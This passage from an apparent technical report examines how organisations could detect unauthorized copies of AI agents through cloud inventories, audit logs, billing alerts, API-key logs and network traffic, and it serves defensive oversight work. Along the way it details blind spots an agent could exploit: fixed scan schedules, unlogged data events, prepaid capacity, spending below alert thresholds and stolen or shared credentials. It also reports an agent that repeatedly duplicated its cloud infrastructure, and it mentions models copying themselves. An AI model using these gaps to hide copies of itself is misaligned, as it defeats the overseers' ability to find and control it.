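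Unapproved software can also build up faster than staff remove it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give a simple model of the number of unapproved scripts, automations and other artifacts in month *t*, written *X*ₜ:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρn*ₜ

Here *δ* is the share of artifacts that the organization retires or abandons each month, *φ* is the share that are agents, and *σ* is the number of new artifacts each agent makes in a month. The *n*ₜ employees who use unapproved agents each add *ρ* more artifacts. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the total grows exponentially. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, raising *δ* from 0.05 to 0.15 stops the exponential growth but still leaves ten unapproved artifacts per employee. The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so the model does not predict what will happen in a real company. But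 it gives a condition under which *U* would become too long for anyone to check.

The best remedy is to make approvals machine-readable. CNCF describes an arrangement called GitOps, in which an agent can propose a change to a configuration file, but a person must approve it, and a separate program applies only the approved files. Those files can serve as *A*, and they are detailed enough for a computer to do the subtraction. The result would immediately show a container that someone started another way. The method still depends on the reviewer understanding the change and on the running container doing what the file describes. A false ownership label or description can hide the fact that it doesn't.

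### Scans and audit-log events

An inventory lists the resources that exist when the scan runs. Suppose scans run every *T* hours, and a resource starts at a random time and runs for *L* hours. If *L* is at least *T*, at least one scan will find it. If *L* is shorter, a scan will find it only if it starts within *L* hours before the scan, so the probability is *L*/*T*. A 40-minute job therefore has about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a daily scan and a 67 percent chance in an hourly one.

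Repeating a scan improves the odds of finding a short job only if the timing varies. A 40-minute job that runs once a day at random times has about a 57 percent chance of appearing in at least one of 30 daily scans. If it runs at 3 a.m. every day and the scan runs at noon, the chance is zero. Canale and Soulis ran into this problem when they tested a detector on a program that imitated an agent with an intermittent connection. Scans came at nearly the same moments in every run, and detection depended on whether the last one began before the program closed its connection. That timing, rather than user rights, explains why they found the program in three of five runs with an ordinary user's rights and in none of five with an administrator's. When the researchers scanned at random intervals instead, 15 of 40 scans found it. Random timing also makes it harder for an agent to learn the schedule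 and avoid the scans.

The audit log doesn't have this problem, because the provider records a request to create a machine however briefly the machine runs. According to *How CloudTrail works*, AWS's audit log typically delivers an entry about five minutes after the request, though AWS does not guarantee this. Every account automatically has a searchable history of the past 90 days, but each search covers only one account and one region. An organization that wants a longer or wider record has to set one up. It can create a single log that covers all its accounts and regions and that the individual accounts cannot change or delete, which is useful if an agent controls one of them.

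The log also has gaps. Its default history contains only management events, such as creating a machine or changing its permissions, and omits data events, such as writing a file to cloud storage or running an existing function. An agent could therefore save its memory to an existing storage area, or run inside an existing function, without adding an entry to that history. Starting a second process on an existing machine is not logged either, because it involves no request to the provider. The history goes back only 90 days, so it would no longer show that an agent created a monthly timer a year ago, but a scan today would find the timer.

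Scans and logs are therefore most useful together. Investigators can take Monday's inventory, add everything the log shows as created since then, and remove everything it shows as deleted. The result should match Tuesday's inventory. If Monday's list has 5,000 resources and the log shows 300 creations and 280 deletions, Tuesday's should have 5,020. If it has 5,023, at least three resources appeared without a creation record. Investigators should compare identifiers as well as totals, since one unexplained addition and one unexplained removal would cancel out.

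Configuration histories fall between the two, depending on how often they record. AWS Config can record changes as they happen or take one record a day. AWS's *Changing the recording frequency for the customer managed configuration recorder* explains that the daily setting keeps only the latest state from the past 24 hours, and only if it differs from the last recorded state. If an agent enlarges a machine at noon, uses it for a few hours and restores the original size by evening, the daily record will show no change.

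Two official US inventory rules allow fairly long gaps between updates, so an organization could meet both and still never list a short-lived copy. Binding Operational Directive 23-01, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in October 2022, required civilian federal agencies to run automated discovery of their networked equipment every seven days. A machine that runs for 40 minutes has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in a weekly scan, and one that runs for three days has a 43 percent chance. The directive also excludes short-lived assets such as containers, where a client copy could easily run. CM-8, a control in the security catalog of the US standards agency NIST, requires an accurate inventory of all of a system's components but lets each organization decide how often to update it. An enhancement for more sensitive systems calls for automated detection of unauthorized components,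 which is effectively the set-difference test.

### Unused regions and outside accounts

The test works best in regions where the organization runs nothing. *A* is empty there, so every machine in *O* is a candidate. Staff often neglect these regions because nothing should be in them. AWS Resource Explorer builds its full index of a region only when someone first searches there, unless the organization has turned on searching across regions. Blocking the creation of resources in unused regions is safer still. The organization then needs to watch the audit log only for failed attempts and changes to the block.

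Accounts outside the organization are much harder to check. An employee might open one with a personal payment card, or an agent might use credentials stolen from another company. The hospital cannot list the machines in these accounts, so *U* can be empty while a copy runs in one of them.

The hospital may still have records of how the copy got out. Its audit log could show that an agent shared a disk snapshot with an unfamiliar account, or gave an outside account permission to read its files. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes an alert that is triggered when an agent's account makes an unauthorized call to an outside project. The alert was still in preview, and Google rates it low severity by default, so staff who look only at serious alerts would miss it. A small transfer over an ordinary internet connection might not appear in the provider's audit log.

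### Why a listed machine may not look like an agent

Even a complete inventory may include a copy that nobody recognizes. A sample entry in Google's documentation for a running virtual machine lists the machine's type and size, its creation time, a 10-gigabyte disk with Ubuntu Linux, its network addresses and the service account under which it runs. The entry doesn't show whether the machine is running a website, a database or an agent. The service account is the project's default one, which other machines may share. Customers can set up a separate tool to collect information from inside the operating system, but a list of installed software may not include the agent, because a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that needs no installation.

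Investigators might instead look for agents by how they behave. An agent keeps a connection to a model and runs commands between replies. Canale and Soulis tested how distinctive this pattern is on a Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents. Each called a real model service or a stand-in, and most also ran harmless commands. The test also included three AI components that were not agents, such as a client that called a model but had no tools. Nine harmless workloads served as controls, and three of these were "behavioural twins". A twin ran the same script as one of the agents, with the same timing and commands, but connected to an ordinary web service instead of a model.

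The researchers ran everything five times and compared four detection methods. The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most runs with an ordinary user's rights.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A script interpreter with a web connection that also runs commands | 9 | 4 | 1 |
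| Any program with a web connection that also runs commands | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. A detector that considers only behaviour must give the same answer for two programs that behave identically, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. Agent Detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, which was the only difference between an agent and its twin. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that finer behavioural signs, such as the timing of a model's streamed answers, might separate real agents from real automation, but they did not test this.

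Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had corrected the tool after it failed on some of the same programs. The tool detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs each. With 12 agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74 to 100 percent, and all the tests were run on one computer. The scans also came within seconds of each agent starting, when detection was easiest. Many model providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, so the tool identifies them from the computer's temporary record of names it has looked up. In a separate test with four such providers, the tool could no longer identify any connection after 295 seconds, even though all the agents were still connected. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that uses one of these providers.

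Agent Detector completely missed three more test agents. One reached its model through an unknown intermediary, another ran for only five seconds, and the third ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. The same methods would have similar problems in the cloud, where detection software has to run inside each machine or container to monitor activity there. An agent with administrator rights could start a machine without that software.

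Even a perfect agent detector could not tell an unauthorized copy from the approved original. A second instance of the hospital's scheduling agent has the same software as the approved one, calls the same model and runs the same sorts of commands. The detector would shorten the search by picking out the agents from thousands of other resources, but it would flag both instances, and only the approvals could show that just one should be running.

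### Agent registries and identities in 2026

A registry of agents is meant to supply those approvals. CNCF recommends that each entry record an agent's owners, purpose and permissions, but in August 2026 it found that the open-source tools for this were still immature. None of the projects at its highest maturity level covers all of agent discovery and control. A newer project, agentregistry, catalogs agents and scans connected systems for unregistered ones. Its developers applied in March 2026 to join CNCF's program for early-stage projects, and the application was still under review in August. CNCF suggests that organizations may not need a new tool, since Backstage, an existing software catalog, can list agents with named owners.

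Cloud providers have tools that find or monitor agents, but mainly the kinds they already support. Google's threat detection covers agents deployed on its own Agent Runtime, so it doesn't cover a copy on an ordinary virtual machine. Its monitoring process can also take up to a minute to start, so a very brief copy could finish before then. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's Defender now finds agents on employees' computers using a list of known products. Defender counts one agent for each type that a person runs on a given computer. That is sensible for tracking which tools people use, but a second instance of the same agent under the same user on that computer doesn't add to the count.

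Giving each agent its own identity makes the audit log much more useful. CNCF recommends that an agent never use a developer's credentials or a shared administrator account. If the hospital follows this advice, its investigators can search the log for every resource created under the scheduling agent's identity, and the list may be short enough to check by hand. If the agent shares an account with six administrators, the investigators first have to work out which of the seven made each request.

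Even if each agent has its own identity, a copy that takes the original's credentials will appear in the log under the same name. A copy can also pass checks on software. CNCF recommends that clusters refuse container images without a valid digital signature, which would stop many improvised programs, but a copy started from the approved agent's own image carries the approved signature. To tell instances apart, the hospital would have to issue each one a separate short-lived credential and renew it only while a current approval covers that instance. A copy could then work only by sharing an approved instance's credential, which might show up as one credential in use from two machines at once.

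## Bills and spending alerts

A cloud bill may contain evidence of a copy that an inventory missed. The provider wants to charge for everything it supplies, so it meters even a 40-minute job that starts and ends between two daily inventory scans. But the charge appears late, and a small one is easy to miss in the normal variation of a large bill.

### How use becomes a charge

Cloud providers measure each kind of resource in its own unit, such as hours for a virtual machine, gigabytes per month for storage and tokens for a hosted model. They multiply the amount used by a price, take off any discounts and add a line to the bill. A machine that costs 10 cents an hour and runs for 40 minutes adds about 7 cents. The bill breaks charges down by account, service, region and type of use, so the hospital could see, for example, that the 7 cents was for a virtual machine in São Paulo.

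For model calls, the line can also identify the caller. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* reproduces sample lines from AWS that show a user named Bob spending 19.8 cents on text sent to Claude Opus 4.6 and 99 cents on the text it returns. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced this breakdown in April, and customers have to turn it on. If the hospital gives each agent its own role (a named set of permissions), it gets a separate total for each agent. A client copy that uses the original's role would show up only as a rise in that agent's total.

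Customers can also group charges by tag, but tags don't always appear in the cost data. Microsoft Azure shows a tag in its cost reports only after refreshing the data, and only while the resource is running and producing usage records. Some types of resource never pass their tags to the cost data. If an agent starts a machine without a tag, the machine's cost appears among the untagged charges. An organization that tags nearly everything should have few of these, so they are a good place to look for unauthorized copies.

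After staff find an unexplained charge, they still have to work out who caused it. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes a new AWS tool that uses the audit log to trace a change in cost to the user or role behind it. The tool makes recommendations but does not shut anything down.

### Budgets and anomaly detectors

A budget compares spending with a figure someone has chosen. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent normally costs $2,000 a month, and managers set a limit of $3,000 with an alert at 80 percent. If a copy costing $75 a day starts on the first of the month, the alert goes out on about day 17. A daily budget is much quicker, because AWS checks it once a day and sends an alert if the previous full day's spending was over the limit.

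An anomaly detector learns from past bills what normal spending looks like. Since November 2025, AWS's detector has compared the latest 24 hours with the same hours on earlier days, instead of comparing an unfinished day with complete ones (AWS, 2025). Microsoft's detector forecasts each day's use from the previous 60 days, so it can account for regular patterns such as a spike every Monday. Staff don't have to choose a limit for each service, and the expected spending adjusts as the business changes.

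The drawback is that a copy's cost can become part of the detector's baseline. This happens if the copy was already running when the history began, and it may happen gradually if the copy started later. AWS's detector also needs 10 days of history before it can find anomalies in a new service. An agent could therefore start a copy in a service that the account has never used, and the history would consist of the copy's own spending. A budget of a dollar a day for that service would catch the copy after the first full day.

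Detectors also have thresholds so that staff do not get an email about every small change. By default, AWS sends an alert only if spending exceeds the expected amount by at least $100 and by more than 40 percent. A copy costing $75 a day would reach the $100 threshold on its second day if the detector treats both days as one anomaly. It would pass the 40 percent threshold only if normal spending is below $187.50 a day. Customers can lower both thresholds, but they will then get more false alarms.

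For agents, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then setting a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. It also suggests an alert when a session's token use reaches five times the average. That should work well for an agent stuck in a loop. But a second copy working at the same pace as the first would double the number of sessions without changing the average session, so the hospital would also have to watch total token use. AWS also recommends a billing detector for each agent's tag, as a backstop to catch gradual increases.

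### How late the alerts arrive

Most alerts go out only after the provider has converted usage into charges, which takes time. The delays in the table come from current AWS documentation, Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* and Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*.

| Tool | How it decides | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | A limit chosen by the customer | Updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, using billing data that may itself be late |
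| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | A learned baseline | Up to 24 hours after the use |
| Google Cloud standard anomalies | A learned baseline | The next day |
| Google Cloud early anomalies (preview, some AI services) | A learned baseline and estimated costs | 20 to 40 minutes after the use |
| Azure anomaly detection | A forecast from 60 days of use | 36 hours after the day ends |

Azure's delay runs from the end of the day in UTC, so if a copy starts just after midnight, Azure checks its first day about 60 hours later. AWS also warns that customers may spend well past a budget before the alert reaches them.

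Some charges arrive too late for a detector to catch. Broadcom's *Anomaly Detection report did not consider a spike on a certain day* explains that AWS may still be sending cost data for November well into December. If late data creates a spike on 19 November, the detector in CloudHealth, Broadcom's cost-management product, will not flag it because the spike was not in the data when the detector examined that day. Investigators looking for an old copy should therefore check the final bill, even if no alert came at the time.

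Companies can shorten the delay by estimating costs from usage records before the bill is ready. Google's early alerts do this. The software company Jamf does something similar with its Bedrock logs, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*. Jamf multiplies each user's tokens by the published prices and checks the day's total against a limit every 15 minutes.

Some newer tools block spending as well as reporting it. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announces spend caps that stop further use of an AI service within minutes of reaching a monthly limit. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck) reports that Amazon introduced Bedrock Gateway at its 2026 re:Invent conference. The gateway enforces a dollar budget for each user, group or application before a request reaches the model. These limits would contain a copy that spends heavily,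 but one that spends little could run on the original agent's budget for months without reaching them. The gateway also can count only the requests that pass through it.

### Two expensive days in 2026

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, using access keys kept on a virtual machine. Attackers took the keys and ran up $14,000 in calls to Claude in one day. The agency expected the chatbot to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and cost less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had made every model available by default since 2025.

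If the attackers spent the money evenly through the day, they were spending about $583 an hour. An alert after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $100, while one a day later would have arrived after the money was spent. AWS used to bill Claude models as third-party products, which its anomaly detector did not monitor. It is therefore doubtful that a detector for Bedrock alone would have shortened the wait, as InfoQ suggests it would. AWS (2026) extended the detector to these models only on 19 August. Before then, customers had to set a budget to get alerts about Claude charges.

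The other case involved an agent that duplicated its own infrastructure. Its operator had given it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network on which hobbyists practice internet routing. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message of 9 May, in which it introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked an administrator to register it.

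The agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and functions. InfoQ reports that it then repeatedly applied the template for this infrastructure, creating another set of resources each time. The operator noticed a day later, when the charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

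InfoQ describes the extra machines as equipment for the scan, not as copies of the agent, and in the agency's case the attackers may have had no agent, since criminals can also resell stolen model access. Both cases still show roughly how soon each kind of record appears. Within minutes, the audit log records a request to create a machine or call a model, and the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. InfoQ therefore recommends setting up alerts on the requests themselves before giving an agent its first credential.

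That is good advice for a small agency, where almost any new machine is a surprise, but in a hospital with an autoscaler the same alert would go off all day. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, suggests limiting the alert to large machines. That would have caught the DN42 agent, but it would miss a client copy on the smallest machine available. Nobody in either case was trying to keep spending low, but an agent trying to keep its copy running would have good reason to.

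### A copy that costs $75 a day

Suppose a copy adds a steady $75 a day to the bill, or a little over $3 an hour. Goldstuck gives the price of Amazon's new Ergo model as $1 per million input tokens. At that price, $75 would pay for about 15 tasks of 100 steps each, using the simple design where each step resends the whole history. How soon staff could notice the increase depends on how much the bill already varies from day to day.

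A cumulative-sum test is a standard way to find a small, lasting increase. Each day, staff take the amount by which spending exceeds the expected figure, subtract half the increase they are looking for ($37.50 here), and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. Random highs and lows mostly cancel out, while a steady increase pushes the total up until it crosses an alarm threshold. The average delay in days is approximately

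*D* ≈ 2(*σ*/*δ*)² ln *γ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of daily spending (the noise), *δ* is the added cost, and *γ* is the average number of days between false alarms when there is no copy. The formula assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one day to the next, and that staff know the size of the increase in advance. Real cloud spending has weekly patterns, slow trends and price changes, so the following figures are only illustrations.

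Setting *γ* = 365 allows one false alarm a year. If staff monitor the whole organization's bill, and it varies by $1,500 a day, *σ*/*δ* is 20 and the formula gives a delay of about 4,700 days. If the copy is in a separate account that varies by only $30 a day, *σ*/*δ* is 0.4 and the delay is about two days. The noise is 50 times smaller, and because the formula squares it, the delay is 2,500 times shorter.

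The 4,700-day figure overstates the wait because the formula is accurate only when *γ* is large compared with the delay, and here a false alarm would come first. A closer approximation puts the average wait for an alarm at about 210 days with the copy and 365 days without it. An alarm would therefore be very weak evidence of a copy.

Splitting the bill can increase false alarms, because each extra monitor can raise its own. With 200 accounts and one false alarm a year from each, staff would get one roughly every two days. To return to one a year overall, each monitor has to be 200 times less prone to false alarms. This makes detection only slightly harder, because *γ* enters the formula only through its logarithm. The table assumes that the $1,500 of noise comes from independent, equally variable accounts or services, so each has $1,500 divided by the square root of their number.

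| What each monitor covers | Number of monitors | Daily noise in each | Days between false alarms, per monitor | Delay from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole organization | 1 | $1,500 | 365 | 4,700 days (outside the formula's range) |
| One account | 200 | $106 | 73,000 | 45 days |
| One service in one account | 2,000 | $34 | 730,000 | 5 days |

A better detector cannot make up for a noisy total, because under these assumptions the cumulative-sum test already has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its rate of false alarms. Separating the account's spending from the rest shortens the delay by months, and even a crude rule then does nearly as well. In the quiet account with $30 of noise, if staff investigate every day on which spending is more than $90 (three standard deviations) above normal, they catch the copy after about three days on average and have a false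 alarm about once in two years. A cumulative-sum test with the same rate of false alarms takes about two days.

Splitting also prevents changes from canceling out. AWS gives the example of an account in which storage costs jump while machine costs fall by the same amount. A monitor on the account's total would miss the jump, but one that tracks each service separately would detect it. Running each agent in its own account, as InfoQ recommends, would help in the same way, at least for copies that stay in that account. Any charge in an unused account or region is a reason to investigate.

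None of this helps much with finding dormant copies. A snapshot that costs $2 a month, or about 7 cents a day, would be too small to notice even in the $30 account's total, though it might stand out as a separate line in an otherwise empty part of the bill.

### Use that does not raise the bill

Some copies don't add to the bill, although every calculation so far assumes they do. Large customers often buy capacity in advance at a lower price, for example by committing to a year of machine time or paying a flat fee for a guaranteed rate of model calls. A copy that uses only spare capacity adds nothing to the bill. Google's spend caps don't help either, because fixed commitment fees stay the same whether or not anyone uses the service.

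AWS offers budgets for prepaid machine capacity, but those that track utilization send an alert when use falls too low, to help customers avoid waste. An unauthorized copy running on idle capacity would raise utilization and could even stop an alert that staff had been receiving. A sudden rise in the use of prepaid capacity that no team can explain deserves the same attention as a rise in cost.

Free credits can also hide a copy. If a start-up has $10,000 in promotional credits and nothing else uses them, a copy costing $75 a day could run for 133 days before the start-up owes anything. Google's standard detector avoids this problem by measuring costs before it subtracts promotional credits. AWS's detector uses net costs after discounts, but AWS lets customers exclude credits from a budget. Customers with credits should do this so that the budget tracks what the account uses instead of what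 it owes.

A copy may also run on a machine that the hospital already pays for. If the scheduling agent starts a second process on its own server, the price of the server stays the same. A client copy would still add token charges, unless the hospital pays a flat fee for tokens. A full copy on idle accelerators that the hospital owns or has reserved may not change the bill, and only a record of accelerator activity could reveal it.

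Finally, the copy may use another company's account or key, in which case that company is charged. The agency in InfoQ's case noticed because its usual bill was tiny. A company that spends $50,000 a day could pay for a $75 copy for a long time without noticing.

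## API keys and the model provider's logs

A client copy needs very little computing power because its model runs somewhere else. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a consumer laptop with an internet connection is enough. They estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens of output a day for about $75. The model provider's chips would produce all of those tokens, about 58 a second, while the agent might appear in the hospital's inventory as a nearly idle machine costing a few dollars a month.

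A copy of an agent must call the model for every step, even if it slows down to attract less attention. A copy that takes one step every 30 seconds makes 2,880 calls a day, and one that runs for only 20 steps each night makes 20. The provider logs all of these calls, but it is difficult to tell them from the approved agent's.

### What the logs contain

Some logs have an entry for every call. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reproduces two kinds from Amazon Bedrock. The entry in AWS's audit log gives the user, access key, time, region, model, source network address and client software, but not the text or the token counts. Those are in a second log, which the customer has to set up. Brucato's sample entry from the second log has no source address. Both entries have a request ID, so investigators can match them.

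The audit-log sample is marked as a management event, so it would appear in the history that AWS keeps automatically. A hospital that had not prepared for an investigation could still list the IP addresses that had called its Bedrock models over the past 90 days. The search has to cover every type of call. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), calls through a newer Bedrock interface appear under a different name, so a rule written for the older interface misses them.

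Customers who buy directly from a model's developer can also get reports of total use. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* breaks token counts down by key, model and workspace (a group of keys), in intervals as short as a minute, and the figures usually appear within five minutes. OpenAI's *Usage* describes a similar report that also gives the number of requests. Neither report includes the caller's address. Anthropic's report has a geographic field that shows where the model ran, which an investigator could easily mistake for the caller's location.

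| Record | Who made the call | Time | Tokens | Source address | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS audit log (2024 sample) | User and access key | Each call | No | Yes | No |
| AWS invocation log (2024 sample) | User or role | Each call | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic usage report | Key and workspace | Totals by minute, hour or day | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI usage report | Key, project and user | Totals by interval | Yes, with number of requests | No | No |

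Totals are enough for one useful test, which compares the provider's count of requests with the customer's own. Suppose the scheduling agent has its own key, and the hospital sends all the agent's calls through a gateway that counts them. If the gateway counts 1,240 requests in a day and OpenAI's report shows 1,310 for that key, the hospital has 70 requests to explain. Some may be retries that the gateway counted once. On almost any bill, 70 extra calls would be too few to notice, but they stand out here because the two counts should be nearly equal. The gateway has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could change the count.

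Timing can be even stronger evidence. If the agent's machine was off for maintenance between 2 and 4 a.m. but the logs show tokens used with its key at 3 a.m., something else was using the key.

### One identity for each approved instance

An API key works for anyone who has it. Suppose the hospital uses one key for the scheduling agent's 12 replicas, two developers' laptops and a reporting script. Calls already arrive from many places at all hours, so calls from a sixteenth user, an unauthorized copy, might not stand out. If the key has no expiry date, the copy could keep using it for years. Staff would also hesitate to revoke the key on suspicion alone, since that would cut off the 15 legitimate users.

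Giving each approved instance its own identity and a short-lived credential avoids these problems. An instance gets its first credential by proving to an identity service that it is running on the machine named in its approval, and then has to renew the credential, for example every hour. A copy that took the credential at a random moment could use it for half an hour on average. After that, it would have to take each new credential or request a renewal itself. If it requested a renewal, the service would receive requests from two places for an identity with one approved user, which investigators could notice without a statistical baseline.

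Suppose the call log for one such identity contains these five entries:

| Time | Apparent location | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:04 | Frankfurt | 41,000 |
| 10:12:19 | São Paulo | 9,000 |
| 10:12:31 | Frankfurt | 42,000 |
| 10:12:50 | São Paulo | 10,000 |
| 10:13:02 | Frankfurt | 43,000 |

A bank would block a card that a customer appeared to use in both cities within 15 seconds, because nobody can travel that fast. A container can stop in one region and start in another almost at once, so one instance moving could explain a single jump. But these calls alternate between the cities, and a single instance would have little reason to move back and forth every few seconds.

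The token counts also suggest two instances. In the simple design, where each step resends the whole history, an instance's calls grow steadily longer. The log contains two such series, one rising from 41,000 tokens and the other from 9,000, as if a second instance had started with only the stored notes. This pattern would be visible even if both instances used the same network address.

There are innocent explanations for all of this. Databases that match IP addresses to locations contain errors, and a company's private network may send its traffic out through several countries. During a software update, the new version often starts before the old one stops. An engineer may have borrowed the credential to investigate a fault. A sub-agent with short instructions would produce its own series of token counts, and if its traffic left through Brazil, it could produce exactly this table.

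Staff can check most of these against network settings and update records. If they have the text of the calls, they can compare the two histories directly. If the histories begin with the same instructions and memory but then record different work, they come from two instances of the agent.

### What the model provider can see

The hospital can apply these tests only to its own keys and identities. The model provider has logs for all its customers and holds the text of each call at least until it has answered, so in principle it could notice the same agent running under several accounts.

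Comparing instructions alone would give the provider far too many false alarms, because many customers run the same open-source agent software with the same built-in instructions. An agent's memory is more distinctive. For example, notes about one hospital's operating theatres should normally reach the provider from only one customer. To look for repeats, the provider could cut each prompt into overlapping runs of 20 words, convert each run into a short code called a hash, and count how many codes two accounts share. The provider would have many chances to match a copy that resends its history, but might have none if the copy had summarized its notes in new words.

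Privacy terms limit this kind of search. Bollinger and colleagues report that some providers delete stored records on request and let business customers turn off logging of prompts and replies. Hospitals and banks are among the customers most likely to want that. Storing hashes instead of text would reveal less, but a customer who has paid for no retention may reasonably object to hashes too.

Retention limits make dormant copies especially hard to identify. Suppose a provider deletes prompts after 30 days, and a copy starts running 60 days after the hospital removed the original. The provider no longer has any of the original's text to compare with the copy's. The hospital can avoid this problem by saving the agent's instructions and memory when it shuts the agent down, then asking the provider to search for them later.

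A model provider cannot see a copy that has moved to a competitor's model. Providers could share what they know, but one expert Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would make it happen. The same gap exists when a software vendor builds an agent into its product, because each client gets a filtered report of its own activity and only the vendor can see patterns across clients.

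### Agent identifiers

A common system of identifiers would let different organizations recognize the same agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about the instance available to anyone dealing with it. Someone who came across a malfunctioning agent could then find out whom to contact to shut it down.

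Finding copies depends on identifying individual instances, because the original and the copy would share any identifier for the model or the product. A label alone proves little, since a copy can repeat the original's label or omit it. An identifier becomes a real check if a secret credential backs it and if model providers and other services refuse callers without a valid credential. An agent that runs its own model doesn't need access to a model provider, but it may still need access to other services.

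Standards bodies began with nonbinding papers. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to websites, published a white paper on identity for AI agents. In February 2026, a NIST center invited comments on a concept paper about how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do. These papers can help a hospital design its own system, but they do not require a model provider to check whether two callers are using one instance's identity.

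### Watching traffic to model providers

Outside observers might detect client copies without access to any logs, because the copies' calls have to cross a network. This idea is central to a June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 observable traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. In their summary, they call traffic to the few companies that serve frontier models the most reliable detection point currently available. One interviewee estimated that running such a model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs. Few organizations can provide that at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to contact one of them at every step.

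There is little evidence that this is the most reliable point of detection. The claim comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, who called it "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." Only four of the 14 interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure. In the study's table, this trace has high detection value but only medium feasibility. Two other traces rate high on both: transcripts of AI misbehavior that users share, and output far more elaborate than the task required. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their methods against real incidents, because nobody has confirmed any.

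They also concede two points that weaken the case for watching traffic. Ordinary software now calls model providers so often that volume alone is a poor signal, and abnormal use shows up only when its scale or timing is unusual. If an agent runs its model locally, the outside traces are "close to zero." Several interviewees were less concerned about local models because those that run on consumer hardware reason poorly. But an agent may not need a frontier model to keep itself running, since the open-weight models in Palisade's experiment sometimes copied themselves successfully.

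Traffic is much better evidence for an organization that knows what each of its machines is for. The hospital's backup server has no reason to contact a model provider, so even ten connections in a night would justify a look. Thousands would be normal on the machine that runs the scheduling agent. Because the connections are encrypted, an outside observer would see roughly the same thing from either machine, which is that a computer at the hospital is contacting a model provider.

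An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag abnormal server behavior automatically had failed ("we never really succeeded at that"), but said hand-written rules for known threats had worked better. A rule that the backup server must never contact a model provider is of this simpler kind and doesn't require learning what normal traffic looks like.

### Stolen model access as a test

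Criminals who steal access to models, a practice known as LLMjacking, leave much the same records as an unauthorized client copy, because both make calls that someone else pays for. LLMjacking caused the $14,000 bill for a day of calls to Claude. Investigators can use real traffic from these thefts to judge these methods, although thieves who resell access have less reason than a hidden copy to keep their use low.

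In May 2024, Brucato, at the security firm Sysdig, described attackers who had used stolen cloud credentials to look for access to ten AI services. He calculated that a victim could lose $46,000 a day in the worst case, if the attackers used Claude 2 at the maximum permitted rate in four regions around the clock.

Sysdig followed up in September 2024 with several months of observations. It had detected more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11 and 15,000 on July 24. Most other days had only hundreds. A volume alarm would easily have caught the two spikes, but it would probably have missed the ordinary days in a company that makes many calls of its own. A client copy working at a modest pace might also make a few hundred calls a day.

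Most of the prompts Sysdig examined were for role-play, so people were largely using the stolen access to chat. Some thieves turned off the log of prompts and replies. AWS's audit log still recorded their calls and the models they used, but investigators could not have compared the callers' histories without the text.

Sysdig also counted how many different addresses used a single set of credentials. If each credential has only one approved user, any number above one is worth investigating. Thieves who resell access can hide this sign. Brucato found evidence that the thieves used a proxy, a server that holds many stolen keys and passes on calls from paying users. Each victim then sees calls from one unfamiliar address, no matter how many people use the proxy. The model provider could still notice one address using keys from many unrelated customers. Legitimate gateways that serve many companies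 produce the same pattern, so the provider would need a list of known gateways.

This resale business has grown. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. The company traced the campaign to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent off.

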